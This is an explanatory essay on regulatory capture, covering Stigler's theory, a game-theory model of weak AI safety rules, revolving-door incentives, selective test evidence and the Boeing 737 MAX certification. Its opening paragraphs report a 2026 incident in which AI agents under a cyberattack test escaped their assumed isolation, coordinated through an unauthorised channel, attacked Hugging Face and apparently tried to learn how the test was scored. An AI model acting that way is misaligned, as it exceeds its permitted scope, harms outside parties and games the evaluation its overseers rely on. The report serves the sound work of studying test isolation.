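A safety test can harm people outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, and assumed the agents were isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and was not part of the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible four days later, on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

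OpenAI and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the incident in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, and were less interested in stealing the answers. OpenAI contained the agents and later announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks.

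Company frameworks that set conditions for releasing a model offer little protection here, because the harm happened during testing. Examining one agent at a time would also have missed the shared channel. One incident can't show how often tests exceed their limits, but it shows that developers need separate evidence that a test is isolated. A developer could write a safety case for the test, claiming that nothing the agents do can affect an outside system. The evidence would include attempts by independent specialists to break out of the test environment.

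### How a weak rule can lower safety

Many AI products involve two companies, one that makes a general model and one that adapts it, for example into a refund agent. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study what happens when a regulator sets rules for one or both companies.

The regulator moves first and announces a minimum safety level for the maker, the adapter or both. The two companies agree how to split the revenue. The maker then builds a model with safety level x, and the adapter raises it to a final level y. Either company can walk away, which leaves both with nothing. In the simplest version, revenue equals y, the maker's safety work costs x² and the adapter's costs (y − x)². With revenue split equally:

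Maker's profit = y/2 − x²

Adapter's profit = y/2 − (y − x)²

Without a rule, the adapter always adds 0.25, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The maker chooses 0.25 for the same reason, so the final level is 0.5. If the maker did nothing, the product would reach only 0.25 and the maker's profit would fall from 0.1875 to 0.125.

If the regulator requires the adapter alone to reach 0.49, the maker can do nothing and rely on the adapter to bring the product up to the legal minimum. The adapter still makes a tiny profit, so it complies.

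| Rule | Maker's level | Final level | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Adapter must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Maker must reach 0.5, adapter 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A drop in safety from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but a weaker rule can cause a larger one. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the maker earns more by continuing to invest, so the rule has no effect. A minimum of 0.5 or above cannot reduce safety below its original level.

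Laufer and colleagues also let the companies renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the 0.49 rule. The maker then takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, the adapter makes no profit, and the final level is still 0.49. They prove that, with these cost formulas, for every fixed split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the adapter backfires.

Rules on both companies help because each can rely on the other to do its part. Without such rules, both would gain from a joint promise to invest more, but the adapter moves last and would profit from breaking it. This may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

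However, the last row of the table both adds a rule for the maker and roughly doubles the adapter's minimum. By the same formulas, a minimum of 1 for the adapter alone would also produce a final level of 1, but it would leave the adapter with no profit. To prevent the backfiring at 0.49, the regulator would only have to hold the maker to the 0.25 it chose without any rule.

The model is theoretical and uses no data from real companies. It assumes that regulators can measure safety as a single number and enforce the minimum perfectly. It also assumes that a safer product earns more, so the effect applies to harms that customers will pay to avoid. Without a rule, neither company in the model would spend anything to prevent a harm that falls only on outsiders and doesn't affect revenue, so even a weak rule on the adapter would be an improvement.

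## What regulatory capture is and how to recognise it

A bad rule counts as regulatory capture only if it results from the industry's influence. Regulators can also set bad rules without that influence. In the model that Laufer and colleagues analyse, a badly chosen minimum safety standard lowers safety even though no company has influenced the regulator. Capture is hard to prove, and economists have disagreed for more than 50 years about how often it happens.

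### How the idea developed

Modern theories of capture start from the economist George Stigler's article *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and get it designed and run mainly for their own benefit. As Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their commentary on the article, he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it.

According to Stigler, an industry may want four things from the state: cash, barriers to new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. It often prefers barriers over cash, because new companies would enter the industry to claim a share of any subsidy. His example was America's limits on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices when $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the refiners just as well. He also noted that the federal airline regulator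 had not admitted a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

Voters would presumably reject rules that benefit an industry at their expense if they voted on them directly. ProMarket (2021) explains that Stigler accounted for such rules using the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose a rule costs ten million passengers $1 a year each and gives five airlines $1.5 million each. The passengers lose more in total than the airlines gain, but each passenger has little reason to fight the rule over $1.

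Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Railways competed with lorries mainly over short distances, so he expected stricter limits where rail hauls were short. As he expected, the limit for four-wheel lorries was about 2,900 pounds higher for every extra 100 miles in a state's average rail haul. But limits were also higher where farmers owned more lorries and where the roads were better. A regulator that only wanted to protect its roads would also have allowed heavier lorries on better ones. The results suggest that several interests, including the public's, influenced the limits.

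Another ProMarket essay lists overclaiming as the first of five weaknesses in Stigler's article. Later events also count against the strong version of his theory. Congress removed most controls on entry to the airline industry in 1978 and to trucking in 1980, over the objections of many of the companies they protected.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991) modelled a legislature that relies on an agency to find out about a company, which may reward the agency for hiding what it finds. Capture depends on the agency knowing things the legislature doesn't, and the legislature can reduce it by changing the agency's incentives. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviewed models of this kind alongside others in which companies offer jobs, supply information or apply pressure.

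*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, treats capture as a matter of degree. In their conclusion, Moss and Carpenter write that compelling evidence no longer supports the older, more extreme diagnoses of capture. The book calls capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation at all, which is a reason to abolish or replace the regulator. It calls capture weak if industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it, in which case there is reason to repair the regulator instead.

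### Weak rules and barriers to competitors

Some people who complain of regulatory capture fear that companies will weaken the rules, while others fear that large companies will support strict rules to keep smaller competitors out. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI mean the second. Their own definition covers both, and most of the experts they interviewed were more worried about weak rules or none.

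| | Rules that are too weak | Rules that shut out competitors |
|---|---|---|
| What the favoured companies gain | Lower spending on safety | Fewer competitors and higher prices |
| Who loses | People exposed to the danger | Customers and new companies |
| Invented example | A minimum test score that every product already reaches | A $2 million licence for every product, however low its risk |
| What to check | Whether the rule reduces harm | Whether a cheaper rule would prevent as much harm |

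A rule can be hard for small companies to comply with and still do nothing for the public. For example, an agency might require a costly annual safety report that nobody there reads.

A good safety rule can also favour large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman softened Stigler's thesis by making this point. Large drug companies can much more easily afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective than small ones can, and the costs of American banking rules passed in 2010 led many small banks to close. This happens because the same cost is a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $2 million safety assessment takes 0.02% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in sales and 20% from one with $10 million.

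A rule that benefits large companies is not enough to show capture. A small company's driverless car can kill a pedestrian as easily as a large company's, so exempting small companies from a safety rule may help them enter the market but leave pedestrians less protected. Large companies also don't always benefit most from regulation. Under the US oil import limits, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received only 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market.

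### When a company can buy silence

Laffont and Tirole's agency hides evidence about a company's costs, but the same reasoning applies to evidence about safety. Suppose an official discovers a fault in a driverless car. If she keeps quiet, the company saves G, the cost of a recall and lost sales. If she reports the fault, she gains R, which includes any bonus, a better chance of promotion and the satisfaction of doing her job, all expressed in money.

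The company can offer her a favour, but favours are expensive to pass on. For every dollar of benefit she receives, the company spends 1 + k dollars. The extra cost k reflects secrecy, legal risk and the waste involved in giving her something other than cash. The company will spend at most G, so the most she can receive is G/(1 + k). In this simplified version of the model, the company can buy her silence if

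G/(1 + k) > R

Suppose G is $1 million and R is $150,000. A secret payment is a crime, so k might be 9, and the official would receive at most $100,000. This is less than R, so she reports the fault. A well-paid job two months after she leaves the agency is usually legal, so k might be only 3. The offer is then worth up to $250,000 to her, which is more than R, so she has a reason to keep quiet.

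The revolving door is the movement of people between regulators and the companies they regulate. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (2023), De Chiara and Schwarz give a further reason why a company may prefer job offers to bribes. An official who accepts the promise of a bribe cannot sue if the company doesn't pay. But everyone can see whom a company hires, so other officials learn that it rewards leniency. De Chiara and Schwarz add that rewarding leniency with jobs can become an industry-wide custom without anyone making an explicit offer, which leaves investigators with no agreement to uncover.

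Each part of the condition suggests a remedy:

- **Raise k.** A cooling-off period makes an official wait before joining the industry. If she values a job that starts in two years at half as much as one that starts now, the offer falls from $250,000 to $125,000, and she reports the fault.
- **Raise R.** An agency can promote people who find faults. Higher pay also helps if an official who hides evidence stands to lose her job.
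- **Give several people the evidence.** If three officials know about the fault and any of them could report it, the company needs to offer more than $450,000 in total, which is beyond its $250,000.

Heavier penalties for faults can also increase the value of the job a company is willing to offer an official. If the fine for the fault rises by $500,000, so does G, and the job offer can now be worth $375,000. Heavy fines may still be worthwhile because they discourage companies from selling faulty cars, but they increase the need to protect the officials who look for faults.

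A complete ban on industry jobs would also deter engineers from joining the agency. De Chiara and Schwarz find that it is usually more efficient to make the right to take such a job depend on what the official reported. For example, an official who reported a fault could join the company at once, while one who reported nothing would have to wait. But an official who honestly found no fault would also have to wait, so she might be tempted to report a trivial one.

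Evidence about the revolving door is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later joined firms defending clients against it had generally pursued tougher cases. They may have been demonstrating their skills to future employers. If so, the prospect of an outside job increased their reward for being strict, which is R in the condition.

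### How selected evidence can mislead a regulator

Regulatory capture can work through favours, but *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that it can also work through unequal expertise and the power to set the agenda. A company can mislead a regulator even when its test results are genuine.

Suppose a driving system fails 10 of 100 tests, and the company submits the results of 50 tests that it passed. If the regulator treats these as a random sample, the formula for failure-free testing gives a 95% upper bound of 3/50, so the regulator concludes that the failure rate is below about 6%, when the system actually failed 10% of the tests. If someone had drawn the 50 results at random, the chance of missing all ten failures would have been about 1 in 1,700.

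Engineers acting in good faith might discard a test because a cable was loose or a map was out of date, and they are more likely to look for such a reason after a failure than after a pass. Each exclusion could be defensible, although together the exclusions remove every failure.

A sceptical regulator could do better if it knew how many tests the company had run, because it could announce that it will treat every missing result as a failure. The company, having passed 90 of its 100 tests, would then want to submit all 90 passes, and the regulator would correctly infer that the other ten were failures. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a general version of this argument in 1981. The argument does not hold if the regulator does not know the number of tests, because the company can say that it ran only 50.

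A regulator can get that number by requiring companies to register each test before running it. It can also choose which results to inspect. If it picked 20 of the 100 at random, it would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure.

Wei and colleagues classify the selective release of information as one form of information capture. A company can also overwhelm officials with repetitive material or persuade them to ask a narrower question.

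### A test for claims of capture

Carpenter set out a standard of proof for capture in a chapter of the 2013 book. Anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute, show that the industry intended and worked for something else, and show that its efforts moved policy away from the public interest and towards its own. Here is how the standard applies to California's decision to let Cruise expand in San Francisco.

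| What the critic must show | Useful evidence | The Cruise decision |
|---|---|---|
| What the public interest required | A stated standard and reasons for it | San Francisco wanted gradual growth, with published performance data before each step |
| That the company sought something else | Applications, emails, records of meetings | Cruise applied to expand at its own discretion and argued that technical performance was a matter for another agency |
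| That its influence changed the decision | A draft that officials altered after a meeting; different treatment of companies with less access | No direct evidence |

One of the commissioners was a former Cruise lawyer. This gave the company a possible way to influence the decision, but it does not show that his past job changed his vote. Since the existing rules set no threshold for the cars' performance, the decision may have been a mistake without being the result of capture. To prove capture, a critic could look for evidence that Cruise had shaped the rules in 2020, or that the commissioners treated it more leniently than other applicants.

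An agency can also treat companies differently for reasons other than capture. In a 2004 model of drug approval, Carpenter showed that an agency with no bias towards industry may approve the first drugs for a disease faster than later ones. Patients without a treatment put more pressure on the agency than patients who already have one. A critic who saw only the approval times might conclude that the early companies had captured the agency. Understaffing, unclear law and honest disagreement about risk can also produce decisions that suit an industry.

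Scholars disagree about whether capture has to be intentional. Carpenter and Moss's definition requires intent by the industry, while the one Wei and colleagues use requires only that industry influence leads to a harmful policy. If honest engineers leave failed tests out of a file and the regulator approves a dangerous car, this is capture only under the second definition. Intent matters for deciding whom to punish but matters less for prevention, because the regulator needs the missing results either way.

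Much industry influence takes place in private, so a critic may be unable to meet Carpenter's standard even when a claim of capture is true. Lack of proof therefore does not clear a regulator. Publishing drafts, meeting records and officials' later jobs would make accusations easier to test.

### Studies of influence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly about the United States. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

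| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| The high status of people in the industry | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many were concerned about the industry's influence. They also disagreed about what the public interest was. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but interviewees named 14 goals in all, including innovation, privacy and legal certainty. A light rule might therefore seem like capture to someone who puts safety first, even if someone who puts innovation first considers it good policy.

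The counts reflect which channels experts had in mind, and the list may have prompted some of their answers. A channel mentioned in 15 interviews does not necessarily have more effect than one mentioned in seven. Private influence may also be the hardest kind for outsiders to notice. The interviews took place before much of the industry's lobbying and election spending.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, revolving doors, exaggerating what a technology can do and disregarding existing laws. They recorded 249 instances of these in 100 news articles. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were the most common justification, appearing in 16% of the articles.

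The choice of articles had a large effect on the results. Researchers had chosen 25 of them because they concerned capture and shared them in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and revolving doors appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. These percentages do not measure how common the practices are, because journalists report what they can discover and consider news.

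Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which corrected some plain mistakes, but another pair of readers might have reached a different total.

Several of the 27 mechanisms also do not meet the definitions of capture given by Carpenter or by Wei and colleagues. A company that breaks a privacy law has not necessarily influenced the people who enforce it, and a company that lobbies may fail. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure the extent of capture or show that any mechanism affected policy, so their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency goes further than their data. The list is more useful as a guide for investigators, who could pick a regulatory decision and check which mechanisms came before it.

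### Why regulators still need the industry

Regulators would know much less if they kept companies away, although that would be the simplest protection against influence. When a sensor log contains 400 error messages, an engineer who built the system can explain which three matter. This is partly why the US Federal Aviation Administration relies on Boeing's employees for much of its checking. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, especially in AI, where government has little expertise of its own.

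Reiss (2014) objects to the presumption that close ties between regulators and industry are always bad. She thinks the label "capture" makes it harder to understand how such relationships work. Close ties might lead an official to overlook a fault, but they could also lead an engineer to mention informally a fault that would never have appeared in a formal report.

A regulator can ask a company for facts without letting it make the decision. Company engineers can explain how a sensor fails in fog, and the regulator's staff can decide how much fog is too much for the car to drive in. But the staff need to know enough to recognise a misleading explanation. The regulator can get some of that knowledge by hiring engineers, paying universities to repeat tests, or asking a competing company's engineers to comment. Competitors are useful critics of one another's products, but they may all want the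 same lenient rule.

### Whether safety rules invite capture

Some writers conclude that governments should be wary of all AI safety rules. In the abstract of *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), reproduced on Longterm Wiki, Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, in which powerful organisations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson draws on Metcalf in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) and points to rapid innovation, companies' superior knowledge and the concentration of resources in a few firms.

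R Street, an American think tank that favours market solutions, explains how sincere campaigners can contribute to regulatory capture. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competitors. In AI, safety campaigners would be the Baptists, and large developers that want to burden smaller ones would be the bootleggers. R Street adds that large developers have a strong motive, because competition has cut quality-adjusted prices for generative AI by about 80% since 2023.

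This shows why a company might want a captured rule, but R Street gives no example of an AI safety law that has driven out competitors or raised prices. The alliance R Street describes would also look the same if the campaigners were right about the danger. To tell the difference, one would have to examine what a particular rule requires and how much harm it prevents.

A rule can also unintentionally become a barrier for small firms. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a threshold set at today's most advanced AI models will cover many more models as the technology improves, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply. He suggests regulating the leading companies instead of individual models.

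Ball, a critic of central regulation, wants government to authorise several private bodies that would compete to certify developers, who would in return receive protection from some lawsuits. The proposal includes safeguards against certifiers winning customers by being lenient. R Street, another critic, prefers private arrangements and cites credit-rating agencies as a model. They are a poor model because the companies whose debt they rated paid them, and they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Private auditors of AI could face similar pressure.

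Dickinson would rely mainly on general law, such as the rules on negligence and fraud, which no single industry wrote for itself. This works best when a victim can identify who caused the harm and afford to sue. It offers less protection against small losses spread over many people.

The risk of capture is no smaller when governments decide not to regulate. A company that can persuade lawmakers to pass a rule that hurts its competitors can also persuade them to pass no rule at all. The critics give good reason to ask who gains from a proposed rule and whether a cheaper one would work as well, but the same questions apply to a decision not to regulate.

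## The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, relying on Boeing employees for much of the checking. By March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators blamed regulatory capture, but other inquiries put more weight on deception by Boeing or on the FAA's lack of staff.

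### What MCAS did

The MAX was an update of a 1967 design, with larger engines mounted further forward. In tight turns at high speed, these engines made the nose rise so easily that the aircraft might not meet the handling rules. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. MCAS activated automatically when a sensor indicated that the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high.

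The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how the role of MCAS grew. The review included specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably when close to a stall at low speed, and it extended MCAS to cover this. The tail has less effect at low speed, so the software needed to move it further. The limit on how far MCAS could move the tail rose from about 0.6 degrees per activation to 2.5.

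The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in ordinary flight. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already had a version of it. Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing offered the tanker's record to regulators as sufficient evidence. But the tanker's version compared two sensors, so its record could not show that a version that relied on one sensor was safe.

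### The hazard rating and the four-second assumption

Aircraft designers rate each possible failure by its consequences. The worse the rating, the rarer the failure has to be.

| Rating | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor | No numerical analysis required |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion, and no single fault may cause it |

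Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as major in ordinary flight and hazardous near the edge of normal operation. If Boeing had rated it catastrophic, MCAS could not have relied on a single sensor.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review questioned how Boeing met even the hazardous limit. Boeing assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those less common conditions, and multiplied this by the chance of a failure:

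1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

MCAS could therefore fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet a limit of one in 10 million. The reviewers thought the guidance Boeing used was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation. But both crashes began in ordinary flight, where the lower rating assumed that the pilots could handle the failure.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, taking one second to recognise the problem and three to react. Because MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, a response within that time would limit how far it could move. The assumption became more important when Boeing gave the software authority to move the stabiliser further.

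| Pilots respond after | Movement with the original 0.6-degree limit | Movement with the 2.5-degree limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The reviewers found no studies to support it, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. Boeing also had contrary evidence from a simulator session in November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and described the result as "catastrophic". This was a good reason to run more trials, although one trial can't establish how quickly pilots usually react.

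Boeing also did not update its safety analysis after extending MCAS to low speeds, because it considered high speed the critical case. It reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, since the pilots would fully correct each one before the next. Its study of sensor faults had examined only the worst combination, in which one sensor failed completely and the other gave false readings. Boeing already rated that combination catastrophic, so it did not revisit the study when it added MCAS. It therefore missed that false readings from one sensor alone had become much more dangerous.

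### How Boeing's employees acted for the FAA

The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were called authorised representatives. Before 2009, the FAA appointed such people individually and they reported to it. By the time of the MAX, Boeing selected and managed them through an internal unit headed by one of its vice presidents.

The unit had about 1,500 people, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. This gave each Boeing aircraft programme an average of two technical staff, some of whom were new to the job. They had to supervise the unit and also approve the items the FAA kept for itself.

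The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, the documents that set out how the company would show compliance with each group of rules. It handed over more as the project went on, including safety documents for MCAS that it had at first kept. Boeing's procedures also discouraged the unit's representatives from contacting the FAA directly. Representatives had to try to resolve concerns inside the unit first. They could call FAA engineers with narrow technical questions, but then had to give the unit a summary of the call.

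The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) identifies four issues that Boeing's authorized representatives knew about but apparently did not report to the FAA.

| Matter | What the representatives did |
|---|---|
| A 2013 plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact" | One agreed to the plan |
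| The simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond | At least four knew of the result |
| The danger of repeated activations and false sensor data | One raised it inside Boeing in 2016, and colleagues discounted it |
| An alert for disagreement between the two sensors, which did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft | One agreed in 2017 to postpone the repair until 2020 |

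The committee accepts that not all of this broke FAA rules. Boeing said it had no duty to share the internal documents that recorded the simulator result. A representative could follow the rules without the FAA learning of a serious danger.

Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million with one customer.

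In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39% of those who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The respondents did the delegated work and were surveyed at the height of the MAX's certification, so the survey is much more relevant than one of general staff. But frightened employees may have stayed silent, or aggrieved ones may have been more likely to respond, and perceptions of pressure do not show how often it changed a decision. FAA interviews with representatives separately led to a formal finding of undue pressure.

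### Two crashes in five months

On 28 October 2018, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day, the same aircraft flew with a different crew. MCAS pushed its nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

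Neither crew knew that MCAS existed. In March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

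Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for a runaway stabiliser, but the order did not mention MCAS. In December, FAA staff estimated that without a permanent fix, the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared new software.

The estimate made the short-term risk look small. If each aircraft served for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft:

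4,800 × 30 / 15 = 9,600

An average of about 300 MAX aircraft were in service during the 132 days between the two crashes, or roughly 108 aircraft-years of service. On these figures, the chance of a second crash in that period was about 1%.

But the estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. If only 90 in 100 did, there would be ten times as many crashes, or about 150. The FAA already knew of two crews who had faced the fault, and the one that survived had needed a third pilot's help. Two cases are too few to measure a failure rate, but they gave the FAA little reason to assume it was 1%.

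On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had cut power to the stabiliser, as the FAA's instructions required, but could not move it by hand at the speed they were flying. After they restored power, MCAS activated again. American and French investigators later argued that Ethiopian investigators gave too little attention in their final report to the crew's mistakes, including their failure to reduce thrust. These mistakes may have made the crash harder to avoid, but they do not excuse a design that relied on pilots to respond correctly within seconds.

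The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. In its later summary of the repairs, FAA (2021) listed reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second. The revised software compares both sensors and activates MCAS only once for each event.

### What the investigators concluded

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had scattered its description of MCAS across many documents and had not updated some of them when the design changed. FAA staff therefore had little chance of understanding the whole system. The reviewers believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Most aviation authorities use delegation, and the reviewers said that its extent does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays properly engaged.

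The House committee's Democratic staff investigated for 18 months and obtained about 600,000 pages of records. They attributed the crashes to Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which they called a result of regulatory capture.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 and 2021 that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old designs, and that its delegation system did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. He also found that the agency's flight-test staff knew that MCAS now worked at low speed, although key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not. This finding complicates the claim that Boeing kept the FAA uninformed.

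In January 2021 Boeing settled a federal charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the change to MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation to airlines, and only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Prosecutors said that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it.

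One of the two was Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737. He discovered the low-speed behaviour in a simulator in November 2016 and told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". If he had not known earlier, his request in March 2016 to remove MCAS from the manual was an honest mistake, but he did not correct it afterwards. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. Prosecutors had failed to prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but the verdict did not cancel Boeing's admission. Prosecutors said in 2024 that Boeing had breached the settlement, but later agreed to drop the case, and a judge dismissed it in November 2025.

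### A captured, deceived or understaffed agency

The House committee's verdict can be checked against Carpenter's standard of proof for capture. The public interest is in keeping unsafe aircraft out of service, which is the FAA's purpose. Minutes and emails show that Boeing had a contrary aim, to avoid extra certification work and simulator training, and its contract with Southwest gave it a reason to do so.

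It is harder to show that Boeing's influence changed the FAA's decisions. The best evidence is the removal of MCAS from the manual. The FAA agreed to it at Boeing's request, but the officials involved lacked a fact that would probably have changed their answer. This fits information capture, but it does not show that the officials favoured Boeing, because they did not know the significance of what they were agreeing to remove.

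Other decisions come closer to favouritism. FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists about lightning protection on the Boeing 787 and rudder-cable protection on the MAX. They also let Boeing omit a modern crew-alerting system from the MAX after the company argued that adding one would be impractical and expensive. The officials knew the relevant facts, but the rules allowed exceptions for impractical changes, and managers can disagree with specialists for honest reasons. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 43% of the safety staff who responded thought that the agency delegated too much, and 49% believed that it would not address safety concerns. The survey is evidence of a troubled organisation, but it can't establish why managers sided with Boeing.

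Deception explains much of what happened before the first crash. Levin (2020) reports in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* that congressional investigators accused Boeing of deception and the government of significant errors. But deception doesn't explain why FAA flight-test staff failed to pass on what they knew. It also doesn't fully explain the decision to keep the MAX flying, because by December 2018 the FAA knew about MCAS and had its own estimate of 15 crashes.

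A shortage of expertise explains more of these failures. With two technical staff per programme, the agency could not work out how a system functioned from details scattered across dozens of documents. It also had very few specialists in how pilots respond to automation. With more of these specialists, it might have challenged the assumption before certification that pilots would respond within four seconds, and the assumption after the first crash that 99% of crews would respond correctly.

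But the shortage was partly a political choice. Manufacturers had long pressed for more delegation, and in October 2018 Congress passed a law, backed by Boeing's lobbying, that encouraged the FAA to delegate more. The law came too late to affect the MAX's certification, but it shows how industry influence can keep an agency dependent on the companies it oversees. Information capture of an understaffed agency therefore fits the evidence best, and the case for deliberate favouritism towards Boeing over MCAS is much weaker. In Moss and Carpenter's terms, this would be weak capture, which calls for repairing the agency rather than abolishing it.

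### The safety record as a defence of delegation

Air travel became much safer during the decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees. The cover letter to the Joint Authorities Technical Review cites a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and only one passenger death on US airlines in more than ten years. This record is strong evidence that a system with extensive delegation can produce safe aircraft.

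The low worldwide accident rate is weak evidence that delegation made flying safer, because engines, pilot training, weather forecasting and air traffic control all improved over the same period. Most flights also used designs that the FAA had certified years earlier, often before manufacturers managed their own representatives. The MAX had two fatal crashes in well under a million flights, so the worldwide average was a poor guide to the risk of a new design with a new automated control.

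### The 2020 reform and the door plug

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several of its provisions address specific failures in the MAX's certification:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical function without a command from the pilots.
- The FAA must review assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates decisions on critical design features.
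- The FAA must approve each representative individually, and manufacturers may not interfere with representatives' work.

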